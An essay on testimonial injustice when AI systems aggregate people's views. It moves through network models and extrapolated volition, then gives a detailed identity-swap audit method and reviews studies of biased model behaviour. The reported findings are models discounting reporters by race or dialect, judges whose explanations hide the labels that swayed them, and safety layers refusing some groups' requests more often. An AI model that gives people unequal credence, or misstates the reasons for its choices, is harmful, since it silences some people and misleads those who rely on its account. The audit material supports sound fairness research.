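| Start | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 26 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 28.4 | 38 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 29.4 | 33.2 |
| Eventually | 50 | 50 | 30 | 30 |

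In the last row, the two groups agree completely, whether or not A discounted B. Yudkowsky's AI is supposed to act where people's extrapolated wishes agree, so it would find nothing wrong with a consensus of 30, since members of B would now give that answer too.

The imbalance in trust causes this, and low trust alone would not. If B also cut its trust in A to 0.1, each group would again contribute half of the consensus, but they would take longer to reach it. If A did not trust B at all while B kept listening to A, everyone would end up at 20.

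The low trust others place in A is a credibility deficit only if the evidence warrants more trust. The model can't show whether it does, because the people in it never learn anything from the world. They only average the opinions they started with, and their trust in one another never changes.

### When the group nobody listens to knows more

In *Those Who Know Better* (2023), the philosopher Jingyi Wu simulated groups that learn from the world. A dominant group ignores or discounts what a marginalized group reports, but the marginalized group listens to everyone. Wu argues that this one-sidedness is common because people with little power can't safely ignore those who have it. A woman on a law faculty told the researcher Meera Deo that, by her count, colleagues had passed over her suggestion and then praised a man for repeating it more than ten times.

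Wu's simulated people are like doctors choosing between two drugs. The old drug is known to work half the time. The new one is slightly better, but for all the doctors know, it could be slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a random level of confidence that the new drug is better, and prescribes it only if that confidence is above 50%. The doctors then share their results and update their confidence by Bayes' rule. For example, if "better" means working 60% of the time and "worse" means 40%, one success raises a doctor's confidence from 70% to 78%. The doctors learn nothing about the new drug from prescribing the old one, so if they all give up on the new drug after a run of bad luck, nobody will ever discover the mistake.

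Wu ran the simulation with 3 to 18 people, and between a sixth and two-thirds of them were marginalized. The better option succeeded between 51% and 80% of the time, and each person tried their chosen option between 1 and 20 times a round. Wu ran every combination of these settings 10,000 times.

When the dominant group ignored the marginalized group completely, the marginalized group discovered the truth more often in every combination. It was also faster and chose the better option more often along the way. Except on very easy problems, it even did better than people in a community where everyone listened to everyone.

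That last result seems odd, since the marginalized group has no more information than people in the fair community. But when early results are misleading, people who all share the same information tend to give up on the better option together. A dominant group that ignores some of the evidence keeps trying that option for longer, and the marginalized group learns from those trials.

The community as a whole does worse than a fair one. It succeeds only if the dominant group does, and the dominant group learns as if it were alone. In a community of 18 people, 6 of them marginalized, the other 12 learn as a community of 12 would. Some runs end in a permanent split, where every marginalized person is more than 99% confident in the truth and no dominant person is more than 50% confident in it.

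Extra information explains only part of the advantage. In another version, people were more likely to be connected to members of their own group. With an 80% chance of connection within groups, a 40% chance between groups, and 6 marginalized people out of 18, everyone could expect to learn from 9.8 people, including themselves. The marginalized group still discovered the truth more often, though it usually took longer.

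Wu also tested a dominant group that discounted the marginalized group's reports without ignoring them. With a discount of one half, a success reported by a marginalized doctor in the example above would raise a dominant doctor's confidence from 70% to only 74%. Under this rule, the two groups always ended with the same belief, but the marginalized group reached the truth sooner. The discount slowed the whole community but did not consistently make it more likely to end up wrong.

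Wu's model is more hopeful than DeGroot's, where A's discount permanently reduces B's influence. The people in Wu's model keep getting new evidence, and even discounted evidence adds up. A simulation of humanity's future would get no new evidence from real people while it ran, so the AI would have to supply the experiences its simulated people learned from.

### What an aggregator loses

An aggregator that copies the dominant group's habits gives less weight to the marginalized group, which is the better informed of the two in Wu's simulations. Suppose a run ends with the marginalized group 99% confident in the truth and the dominant group 40% confident. If the aggregator weights the groups equally, it will be about 70% confident. If it gives the marginalized group only the one-sixth share from the DeGroot example, its confidence drops to just under 50%, so it leans slightly toward the wrong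 answer.

The marginalized group does not always know more. In a commentary on Wu's *Modeling Injustice in Epistemic Networks*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman points out that the mechanism needs the marginalized group to have access to the dominant group's evidence. People whom a society shuts out of education may lack that access, and Wu accepts that they may then learn less. (Standpoint theorists have given other reasons to think that marginalized people can know more.)

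Wu's problem also has a right answer that trials can reveal. Moral questions may have no equivalent of a trial. The closest thing is probably testimony from people who live with a practice and can describe what it does to them, but a prejudiced hearer discounts this testimony.

### Learning moral change from old books

No one has built a simulation of the kind Yudkowsky describes, but some researchers have tried to teach AI how moral views change. Current training methods align a model with people's present values, which could entrench any flaws in them. As a remedy, *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) suggests training AI on the history of moral change.

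They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, laws, newspapers and speeches. They then trained two versions of Llama 3, an existing language model, on each century's text to stand in for people of that century. To measure each model's values, they asked it thousands of questions about moral dilemmas, priorities and worldviews, and reduced its answers to 19 numbers.

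The researchers set three tests for an AI system that moves through the centuries. The first is whether the system can keep up as people's values change, and the second is whether it can anticipate later values. In the third, the system's output influences the simulated people, and the system scores well if those people still develop toward the values of later centuries.

Forecasting did not clearly help. On the second test, systems trained with one standard method scored 31.7 when they followed current values and at most 31.3 when they projected a trend. With another method, projecting the trend raised the best score from 23.3 to 29.5. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and acknowledge that their stand-ins reflect historical trends in values only weakly. They also acknowledge that the texts have little cultural diversity, with around 90% or more of each source in English.

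Each stand-in in *ProgressGym* represents a whole century, so the simulation contains no conversation between social groups. It has no explicit rule about who persuades whom, but influence is still unequal, because someone whose words never reached a library has no direct influence on the stand-in for their century. A model that learned about slavery from library texts would probably have been trained on far more writing by slaveholders, legislators and reformers than by enslaved people.

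Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that most text expressing people's values is a biased sample, and that nobody can correct the bias without knowing how the sample came about. Their data processing may add another bias. They had a modern language model clean up the texts and turn older English into modern English, which could have changed how some speakers came across.

The tests also reward a system for predicting what people came to believe, whether or not the change was an improvement. The researchers chose this to avoid building their own moral views into the tests. But it means a system could score well by predicting that a group that went unheard for three centuries would go unheard for a fourth.

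### Sounding morally mature

A simulation could also go wrong because language models talk about morality in a way that few people do. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, such as whether to steal a drug to save a life. Other models then sorted more than 600 responses by psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The first stage is about avoiding punishment, the fourth about upholding rules, and the last two about abstract principles such as human dignity.

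| Kohlberg's stages | Models' responses | Rough share among people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 4% | 30% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 and 6 | 86% | 20% |

Prompt wording made no significant difference, and even the smallest model mostly answered at the top two stages. Some models justified their choices with lofty principles but chose actions that fit a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues suggest that this is *moral ventriloquism*, meaning that training has taught models to talk like morally mature people without the development that such talk normally reflects.

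This is still a hypothesis. The researchers admit that their evidence is correlational and that the argument may be circular, since developers train models to produce language that scores at Kohlberg's top stages. They also go too far in calling answers to different dilemmas logically indistinguishable, because two answers can both appeal to human dignity and still reason quite differently.

Even without the hypothesis, the figures matter for anyone who wants to simulate moral growth with such models. The simulated people would start near the top of the scale, where real people seldom are, so we would learn little from them about how real people get there. Given the mismatch between principles and choices, a simulated citizen might also say that everyone deserves an equal hearing and still give some people's reports less weight, which an observer who read only the speeches would miss.

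### People who are never asked

Prejudice can silence people before they speak, which Fricker calls *pre-emptive testimonial injustice*. If people with power assume that a group has nothing useful to say, they don't ask its members, so there is never any testimony to disbelieve.

Wu's simulation fits this case without any change to the mathematics, because a dominant group that hears a report and ignores it learns no more than one that never receives it.

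Simulating participants gives institutions a new way to avoid asking people for their views. Suppose the city in the bus example stops surveying its night workers and uses a language model to simulate their answers. The model might produce a reasonable complaint about late buses. But it would have no access to the fact that the 11:40 bus failed to come nine times in March, because the only record of that is a list one worker kept. If the city treats the simulated answers as consultation, it won't know that this information is missing.

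By Fricker's definition, the substitution is a testimonial injustice only if prejudice causes it. That would be the case if the city interviewed business owners in person but simulated the cleaners because it assumed they were all much the same.

Language models may encourage that assumption. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found that models' moral answers vary little and lean toward the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. It also cites evidence that models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person they are talking to. A model whose answers vary little within a group but change from one group to another would represent each group's members as nearly alike. These findings suggest that models may do this, but they do not measure how much of the real variety within each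 group the models lose. The Pew Research Center's work on synthetic surveys is more direct evidence that the losses are uneven.

The marginalized group in Wu's simulations did well because its members combined their own results with everyone else's. Flattening would remove what made the group valuable, because a simulated member whose answers come from widely shared text has no results of their own to add.

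An AI that predicts people's future views has to rely partly on simulation, because nobody can interview people as they will be in fifty years. But it can interview them now, and could go back to them as its predictions develop.

### Would knowing more remove the prejudice?

A defender of Yudkowsky's proposal could reply that all this describes a badly built system. The AI is supposed to imagine people who know more, including who has been telling the truth. Solomon, the student who grew up believing that women were bad at abstract thought, would have met the able women at his university. If he still held the belief, his wish to be a better person might remove it, just as Fred's wish to outgrow hatred removes his plan to kill Steve.

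In the DeGroot example, this means that A learns how reliable B is and raises its trust from 0.1 to 0.5. If A does this before the first conversation, the groups settle at 50, as they should. If A does it after one round, they settle at 38, and after two rounds, at about 33. By then B has already adopted much of A's opinion, so A can recover only what remains of B's original opinion by trusting B more. The AI would therefore have to correct people's trust before it simulated their growing up together, and Yudkowsky's list of conditions does not guarantee that order.

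The defence also depends on where the extra knowledge comes from. Fred's case is easy because the AI can look in the boxes. Similarly, it could check a complaint about missing buses against the company's records, and A's members would then learn that B's members had been right. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that people can already check an AI's accuracy against the outside world, but can't check an extrapolated volition that way, because the proposal is "volitional all the way down", with what humanity would want as its only standard of correctness.

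An AI can find out which box holds a diamond by opening it, but it can't check a lot of testimony that way. If a woman says that a custom humiliates her, the AI has to decide whether her statement is part of the knowledge that idealized people would have. If it learned what counts as knowledge from people who discount what she says, its simulation of what people would want if they "knew more" will include those people's facts and leave hers out.

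Yudkowsky recognizes this circularity in the case of wisdom, since the AI can find out what people mean by "wiser" only by consulting their present judgment. He proposes first asking what people would count as wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, then asking those improved people, and so on until the answer stops changing. That avoids an infinite regress, but the result may still depend on the starting point, as it did with the Dawid–Skene loop in the bus example. Yudkowsky doesn't mind if different starting points lead to different stable results, as long as each produces a good place to live, but people whose word counted for little at the start have more reason to be concerned.

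The "knew more" defence works for prejudices that a fact could refute, provided the AI can get that fact from somewhere other than the prejudiced hearers. It is circular when the AI must know whom to believe before it can tell what the facts are. Societies have sometimes escaped that circle without a neutral judge, so an AI might too, but the defence doesn't explain how.

Yudkowsky also considers having a *Last Judge* inspect the predicted outcome before the AI acts, with the power only to approve or stop it. The judge might catch a monstrous result, but a consensus of 30 that should have been 50 would be much harder to spot, especially if the judge belonged to group A.

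### Whether humanity has one volition to find

Some critics think the whole search is a mistake. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) object in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that Yudkowsky's proposal treats every moral disagreement as the result of misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that people's better selves would reject. They argue that no single way of reasoning is correct for everyone, because each community has its own norms about which arguments to accept.

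In a follow-up, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people would eventually agree if they had enough time and information. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can drop without contradiction to get a different geometry. They think that some real disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think, and that societies hold together anyway because courts, legislatures and habits of compromise keep the peace.

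Yudkowsky partly anticipated this. He says humanity may turn out not to want anything coherent, in which case the AI should fail safely rather than force an answer. He also concedes that agreement might be unjust. If only 20% of people proved to be kind after extrapolation, the other 80% might vote to disenfranchise them. He calls this a real possibility but would not let programmers rule it out in advance, because they would be imposing their own values on everyone else.

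The DeGroot example makes the objection harder to answer. Its two groups eventually agree only because the model assumes that people who trust each other a little will keep averaging their opinions. An AI that relied on a similar assumption would find a single volition whether or not real people would ever agree, so its report that humanity's wishes converge would only reflect its model of persuasion.

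But giving up on a single volition does not remove credibility deficits. If each community decides for itself which arguments to accept, some may decide that a woman's word counts for less than a man's. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that what a society considers appropriate can be discriminatory, citing slavery as an example. The institutions they rely on to settle disputes also have to decide whom to believe, and can do so unjustly, as the jury that convicted Tom Robinson did.

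## Testing for prejudice by changing only the speaker's identity

Anyone who can run an aggregator can use an *identity-swap audit* to test whether it gives some groups less credence than others. The tester enters the same statement twice, changing only the *identity cue*, which is anything in the input that signals the speaker's group, such as a label, a name, an accent or a dialect. The tester then checks whether both versions affect the output equally and measures any change in the statement's credibility weight.

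### Where the method comes from

Researchers have long studied hiring discrimination by sending employers pairs of job applications that are identical except for the applicant's name, then counting the replies. Linguists use a similar method, the *matched guise*, in which listeners rate speakers they hear in different dialects or languages. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the matched guise to test AI.

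In 2017 Kusner and colleagues proposed a standard for algorithms called *counterfactual fairness*. A decision about a person meets it if the decision would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Their version relies on a causal model to work out what else would then have been different, such as the person's schooling. Audits of language models usually apply a simpler rule, given by Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*: changing only a sensitive attribute should not alter the output. If *x* is everything else in the input, and *a* and *b* are two groups, the rule is

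*f*(*x*, *a*) = *f*(*x*, *b*).

Language models can give different answers to the same input, so auditors have to tolerate small differences or average over many runs.

### Running the audit

Suppose a city's system reads 20 comments about a bus route and estimates the probability that the late service is failing. The city wants to know whether the system discounts people from the immigrant community to which most night workers belong. It could proceed as follows:

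1. Choose real statements, such as past reports of missing buses.
2. Make two copies of each that differ only in the sender's name.
3. Add one copy at a time to the same set of other comments.
4. Run the system several times on each version and average the outputs.
5. Run it without the statement too, and count the change in output as the statement's influence.
6. Subtract the influence under one name from the influence under the other, and average these differences over all the statements.

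In symbols, the influence of statement *i* with cue *a* is

*w*ᵢ(*a*) = *F*(others + statement *i* with cue *a*) − *F*(others),

where *F* is the average output and a positive sign means that the output moved toward what the statement says. The result of the audit is the average gap over *n* statements:

gap = [(*w*₁(*a*) − *w*₁(*b*)) + … + (*w*ₙ(*a*) − *w*ₙ(*b*))] / *n*.

Suppose the estimate is 0.60 without the night worker's report that the 11:40 bus failed to come nine times. Adding the report raises it to 0.72 under a majority name and to 0.66 under a name common in the immigrant community. The report's influence is 0.12 under the majority name and 0.06 under the other, a gap of 0.06.

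The 0.60 cancels out of that subtraction, so an auditor could find the gap without removing the report. But removing it shows that the change of name halved the report's influence. Removal would also reveal a system that ignored the report under both names, which would otherwise pass with a gap of zero. The Source Preference Index likewise infers a source's weight from the output. If the output is a text summary, the auditor needs an extra step to get a number, such as having readers rate how firmly the summary states the claim.

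An average can hide differences that cancel out. If a name raises the influence of half the statements by 0.1 and lowers the rest by 0.1, the average gap is zero. Kondapally and colleagues therefore also averaged the sizes of the differences, ignoring direction. Chance variation between runs pushes this second average above zero even in an unbiased system, so an auditor should compare it with the same measure for two batches of runs that use the same name.

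### How many statements it takes

The number of pairs an audit needs depends on the smallest gap it should detect, δ, and on how much the paired differences vary, measured by their standard deviation, σ:

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)².

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means that the test will report a gap in only 5% of audits where none exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that it will find a real gap of size δ four times out of five. To detect a gap of 0.03 when the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, the city needs

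*n* = (2.8 × 0.2 / 0.03)² ≈ 350 pairs.

A gap of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 is worth detecting, because the summaries in the DeliberationBank study underrepresented unusual opinions by about that much. Detecting a gap half as large would take four times as many pairs, or about 1,400.

Pairing greatly reduces the number of comments needed. Suppose the influence of individual statements has a standard deviation of 0.3, because some reports are far more informative than others. If the city compared two separate sets of comments instead of two copies of the same set, it would need nearly 1,600 comments in each. More runs per statement also help, but they reduce only the noise between runs, not any variation in the name's effect from one statement to another.

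### Labels and names

A label such as "a Black participant" is the easiest cue to control, because the auditor only has to change one word. But few people state their race when they complain about a bus service, and developers have trained models to be careful with such words.

A model may react to the word for a group rather than to the group itself. Arnold and colleagues used an urn experiment to measure how far models trust a reporter, and they also ran part of it in Spanish. When one OpenAI model gave no weight to a reporter described as "Black", its explanation mentioned identity 65% of the time. With the Spanish translation, *negro*, its explanations never mentioned identity, but with *afrodescendiente* they did 70% of the time. An audit that used only one of these words could badly misjudge how the model treats the group.

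Models disregarded reporters described as tall, left-handed or late more often than reporters with no description, even though these details were irrelevant. An auditor who compared "a Black participant" with "a participant" could therefore mistake the effect of adding a description for an effect of race, so both copies of a statement need a description.

A name is a more natural way to indicate a speaker's race than a label, though it may also suggest their age or class. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) reports that experiments changing such details have found racial, gender and age bias in models' decisions about matters such as hiring and housing.

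### Dialects and accents

People also reveal their backgrounds through how they write and speak. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared these cues with stated identity. They had two open models complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia. In some requests, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others, the user wrote in African American English or Singlish, the English of Singapore, without mentioning identity.

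One model, Gemma 3, failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often for users who said they were Black than for users who said they were white. The gap almost vanished when the user wrote in African American English instead of saying they were Black. The other model never refused anyone.

Haq and Saldías conclude that safety training responds to explicit words about identity but not to dialect. The 7.5-point gap is convincing because those requests differed in one word. The comparison with dialect is weaker because the users who stated their identity also said they were sales executives, while the others mentioned no job. About 98% of the failures were replies such as a request for the full prompt, which look more like confusion than caution.

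Dialect had a clearer effect on how models rated people's words. Kondapally and colleagues used 2,019 tweets in African American English and Standard American English versions that crowd workers had written to preserve the meaning. Three models rated both versions from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including intelligence and rudeness. When the models saw one tweet at a time, they rated the standard versions more favorably on nearly every trait. Most differences were small or moderate. The gap for articulateness was 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations, large enough to detect with about two dozen pairs of tweets.

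The differences generally grew when the models saw both versions side by side, by about half on average for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Labeling the dialects widened the differences further for two models in side-by-side comparisons, but narrowed them for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama when the models saw one tweet at a time.

An audit should present speakers to the aggregator as they will appear in actual use. An auditor can test the theme matching in Britain's Consult tool one response at a time. A system that weighs a tenant's account against a landlord's should be tested with the two accounts side by side, because testing single statements might underestimate its bias.

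Auditors can vary a speaker's accent by cloning voices. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) asked three speech models the same 40 questions in voices with six English accents, with and without hesitations. An AI judge rated the 2,880 answers one by one, and accent had no significant overall effect on how helpful it rated them.

When the judge compared answers in pairs, however, those given to speakers with Eastern European accents lost 192 times and won 142 times, excluding ties. Eighteen people also ranked the answers for Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly below those for American accents. But each accent had only one male and one female voice, so those particular voices may have caused the differences.

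The speech models identified accents correctly 19% of the time, barely above the 17% expected by chance. A model that can't name an accent may still respond to it, so asking the model whether it noticed the speaker's background can't replace an audit.

### Measuring belief

The experiments with dialects and accents measured how models served people or rated their character. These measures don't show whether a model gives some speakers less credibility, because it could give a woman with an Eastern European accent a vague answer and still treat her statements as true.

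Arnold and colleagues came much closer to measuring belief, because they required models to estimate the reporter's reliability before using the report. Reporters told the truth 80% of the time, but the models were not told this. The researchers tried 22 descriptions of the reporter across 6,600 sessions with ten model setups.

The table shows five of the setups. A report counts as disregarded if the model rated the reporter as exactly 50% reliable. The gap is the model's average reliability rating for Black reporters across all sessions minus its average for white reporters.

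| Model | Disregarded, Black reporters | Disregarded, white reporters | Reliability when assessed, Black | Reliability when assessed, white | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high effort | 46% | 9% | 0.85 | 0.81 | −0.094 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low effort | 35% | 47% | 0.99 | 1.00 | +0.055 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% | 0.93 | 0.93 | −0.014 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 39% | 29% | 0.78 | 0.76 | −0.018 |
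| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.86 | +0.050 |

The effect of race differed between models. Luna gave Black reporters less credence overall, while Terra and Opus gave them more. Haiku and Sonnet showed no statistically significant racial difference in how often they disregarded reports. The reporter's age and status also mattered. Luna disregarded a Black elementary-school boy in 77% of sessions and a white one in 17%.

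Luna's average combines its slightly higher trust in the Black reporters it assessed with its habit of disregarding more of them. If a model disregards a share π of reports and assigns reliability *d* to the rest, its average is

(1 − π) × *d* + π × 0.5.

For Black reporters, this gives 0.54 × 0.85 + 0.46 × 0.5, or about 0.69. For white reporters it gives about 0.78.

The two tendencies can cancel out. Luna disregarded a Black male professor in 27% of sessions and a white one in 10%, but gave both an average reliability of 0.77. Auditors who compared only these averages would have found no difference, and those who looked only at assessed reports would have concluded that the model favored the Black professor. Auditors should therefore also report how often each speaker's statement had no influence.

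These tests should also count refusals, which many audits leave out, because a refusal has the same effect on the speaker as being ignored. Claude Fable 5.1 returned no answer in 66% of sessions with Black reporters and 41% of those with white reporters, because a safety layer stopped the request.

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also comes close to measuring belief. It recorded how much models agreed with identical statements attributed to people of different nationalities. Naming a Chinese source lowered agreement on politics and international relations, including for a DeepSeek model. Agreeing with a political claim isn't quite the same as taking someone's word for it, but lower agreement with the same statement means that the speaker's stated nationality affected the model's response.

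### Education and age matter more than gender

Developers often use language models to judge which of two answers is better. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested six such models, most of them now old, on 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of short stories. They gave each text a label describing its author, swapped the labels within each pair, and measured how much the models' choices shifted.

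Education labels had the largest effects among the social cues. On the stories, swapping "educated" and "uneducated" shifted the choices of Alibaba's Qwen3 by 74 percentage points and those of Claude 3 Haiku by 65, in both cases toward the educated author. GPT-4o's choices shifted by only 8 points. The judges also preferred older authors to younger ones, with a shift of 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku.

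Gender labels shifted choices by at most 6 points and in no consistent direction. Labels for Black and white authors had little more effect. These results don't rule out a modest bias. If swapping labels changes one verdict in five, the sample-size formula implies that 100 pairs can reliably detect only a shift of about 12 points or more.

Labels that influenced the judges' choices seldom appeared in their explanations. Age appeared in none of the explanations for choices between stories, and education appeared in only 1.5% of Claude 3 Haiku's. On the factual questions, by contrast, education appeared in 76% of Qwen3's explanations. Race appeared in 46% of them, although the race labels hardly affected Qwen3's choices. A model's explanations can therefore omit a label that influenced its choices or include one that hardly did.

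The effects were generally larger for preferences between short stories than for judgments about which of two explanations was more accurate. Of these two tasks, only judging accuracy is close to deciding whom to believe, so the largest effects in the study are the weakest evidence about testimony.

### Loans, medical advice and juries

Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, studied trust in the sense of relying on someone. In 43,200 simulations, five models made decisions such as how much to lend a business owner and how long to leave children with a babysitter. Age, gender and religion affected the models more, and more consistently, than human participants. Some models favored older and male loan applicants, while others were nearly neutral. A lender can believe everything an applicant says and still refuse the loan, so these decisions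 are only indirect evidence of whether a model believes someone.

The models separated competence from integrity more sharply than people did. Auditors who ask about each quality separately might find out which one a model rates low.

Kearney and colleagues tested whether the way users write changes the facts they receive. They took real people's earlier conversations with chatbots, added a fixed question to the end of each, and gave them to two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen3. Llama's answers to Black and white users differed significantly on nearly half of the medical questions, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

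The differences did not always disadvantage the same people. Both models were generally more likely to advise non-white users to see a doctor, but recommended salaries for them that were lower by at most just over $400. The models were also less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for government benefits, although the question gave the same facts about eligibility. The models may have treated women's statements as less credible, but the experiment can't show whether they did.

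This test also changed more than the speaker's identity. The earlier conversations differed in subject as well as style, and some users may have stated their identity outright. The results show that a user's history can change a model's answers, but not which part of the history causes the change.

In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Cho-Ying Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented American criminal cases. Each case had two versions of the defendant, one who fitted a stereotype and one who defied it. Nearly all the models gave the stereotypical defendant a milder verdict when that defendant's background was likely to appeal to people with the juror's politics, and a harsher one when it was likely to put them off.

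This bias depends on who is listening. The same model may show opposite prejudices when playing a conservative juror and when playing a liberal one. If an aggregator simulates panelists, an auditor would have to vary the simulated listeners as well as the speaker.

Most verdicts stayed the same after the defendant spoke, but in 15 of the 20 models the statement made verdicts harsher on average. An AI model had written a separate statement for each version of the defendant, so the versions differed in their words as well as their backgrounds. Only the verdicts without a statement come close to changing the defendant's background alone, and those can't show whether the jurors believed what a defendant said. A test for testimonial injustice would have every version of the defendant give the same statement.

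### When privileged speakers fare worse

Some audits find bias against groups that usually have more power. Kim and colleagues had five models infer a speaker's intentions from jokes that did not mention anyone's identity. When an able-bodied person told the joke to a disabled person, the models called the intention malicious 46% of the time. When the two switched places, the figure fell to 21%. The models were also harsher on wealthy speakers addressing poor listeners than on poor speakers addressing wealthy listeners.

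The models called a joke about Chinese people malicious 73% of the time when a white person told it to a Black person, but 44% when the Black person told it to the white person. Kim and colleagues don't think models should ignore the social setting, and there is a reasonable case for treating some jokes differently depending on who tells them. But the difference is harder to defend here, because the joke is about a group that neither person belongs to.

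Whether the models agreed to write a joke also sometimes depended on who was mocking whom. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal rate was 67.5 percentage points higher for a wealthy person's joke about a poor person than for the reverse. For xAI's Grok 4, the difference was under 4 points.

*Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) switched people's genders in written accounts of personal conflicts and found that all four models tended to blame women less. The effect was stronger for the other party to the conflict than for the person telling the story. Of the verdicts that changed, 69% to 84% favored women when the other party's gender was switched, compared with 52% to 64% when the storyteller's was.

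Neither study measured belief. A model can treat a man's account of an argument with his sister as true and still judge that he was in the wrong. Even so, these results and the preference for women that Huijzer and Chen found in loan and visa decisions make it unsafe to assume that models simply reproduce past prejudices. An audit should be able to find a gap in either direction.

### Testing a whole aggregator

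No published study appears to have run an identity-swap audit on a complete system that combines many people's statements. Arnold and colleagues' models combined one reporter's statement with direct observation of a chip. Huijzer and Chen changed identities in texts to be summarized, but only one text at a time. The teams behind the British consultation tools compared real responses from different groups, so the content of the responses varied along with the speakers' identities.

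The Habermas Machine's developers came closest to this test in one respect, by measuring how much majority and minority opinions influenced the group's final statement, but they did not change anyone's apparent identity. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that they also checked whether bias in the statements was related to changes in participants' beliefs, and found no relationship.

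The amount of processing required may be one reason for the gap in the research. Suppose an audit tests 350 statements, each in three versions: one under each of two names and one with the statement removed. Running every version ten times takes 10,500 runs. If the system reads 2,000 comments per run, it has to process 21 million comments.

Large consultations also make a single statement's influence hard to see. In a plain average of 2,000 ratings between 0 and 1, one person can't move the result by more than about 0.0005, so an audit designed to detect a gap of 0.03 would find nothing even if the system ignored some people completely. An auditor could instead change the names on 200 comments at once and measure their combined influence. Each block of 200 comments counts as only one pair, so the auditor would need enough separate blocks to reach the same statistical power.

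## What an identity swap misses, and when identity is evidence

If the city audits its whole system and finds that a report of a missing bus has the same influence under either name, that shows only that the system treated those names alike on those reports. The system could still be giving some people less credence than they deserve. A difference in influence would not prove prejudice either, because a speaker's group sometimes affects what the speaker is in a position to know.

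### Disbelieving the story, whoever tells it

A hearer judges both how reliable the speaker is and how plausible the claim is regardless of who makes it. *Speaker prejudice* lowers the hearer's trust in the speaker, while *content prejudice* makes the claim seem implausible whoever makes it. Lowe (2024), in *Testimonial Injustice and the Ideology Which Produces It*, borrows Robin Dembroff and Dennis Whitcomb's example from *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. Dorian says the woman he loves is a genius, and Lord Henry answers that no woman is. Lord Henry rejects the claim because it attributes genius to a woman, not because he is prejudiced against Dorian, who is a man.

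Lowe finds the same prejudice in the trial of Tom Robinson. Mayella Ewell testifies that she offered Robinson a nickel to break up an old piece of furniture, but he says he did it for nothing. The nickel has no direct bearing on who beat her, but in Lowe's reading she lies about it because the jurors could not imagine a Black man helping a white woman out of kindness. The rest of her story also fits what they believe about Black men, while his contradicts it, since he says she made the advances and he resisted. Fricker thinks Robinson's remark that he felt sorry for her destroyed the jurors' trust in him, whereas Lowe thinks it mainly made his story harder to believe. The jurors also reject what Robinson's lawyer, Atticus Finch, tells them about Black people, though he is white.

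The odds calculation used earlier for the five witnesses can include both prejudices:

odds after the testimony = odds before it × *q*/(1 − *q*).

Speaker prejudice lowers *q*, the speaker's assumed reliability, and content prejudice lowers the starting odds. If a juror gives Robinson's story a 5% chance before hearing him, or odds of 1 to 19, and treats Black witnesses as 60% reliable, the testimony raises that chance to only 7%. If the juror then loses all speaker prejudice and treats Robinson as 90% reliable, the chance rises to 32%, which still isn't enough for belief. Lowe imagines a juror reformed in this way and concludes that he would still reject the story. Had the juror started from even odds, the same testimony would have raised the chance to 90%.

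An identity-swap audit would find nothing wrong with the reformed juror, who would also give a white witness's version 32%. A companion test could keep the speaker fixed and change whom the claim is about. For example, a passenger might tell a transit company, "A boy from the housing estate found my wallet on the bus and brought it back. He wouldn't take a reward." In the other version, the boy is from a private school. Sending each version under each of two passenger names gives four combinations. The table shows invented results for a system that estimates how likely each report is to be true.

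| Sender | Boy from the private school | Boy from the housing estate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority name | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Name common in the immigrant community | 0.90 | 0.55 |

Swapping the senders reveals no gap on the private-school version and a gap of 0.15 on the version about the estate boy. The system also rates the estate-boy version 0.20 less credible than the private-school version when the sender has a majority name, and no swap of senders could reveal that difference.

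The 0.15 illustrates another of Lowe's points, that prejudice against a speaker usually depends on the topic. The jurors never doubted that Robinson could break up furniture. An audit that uses only reports of missing buses may therefore overlook a prejudice that appears when the same people complain about the police.

The published study of blame in personal conflicts used part of this design. It switched the storyteller's gender and the other party's gender separately, but it measured blame rather than belief.

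The content test is harder to interpret than the speaker test, because two different claims may not deserve equal belief, while two copies of one report usually do. Guan's models gave spiritual explanations almost no credence to begin with, and many readers will think that was reasonable. The auditor therefore needs to know how often each kind of claim is true. If the company's lost-property office had checked many such stories and confirmed the same share of each kind, the system should believe both about equally, provided the staff checked the estate boys' stories as carefully as the others.

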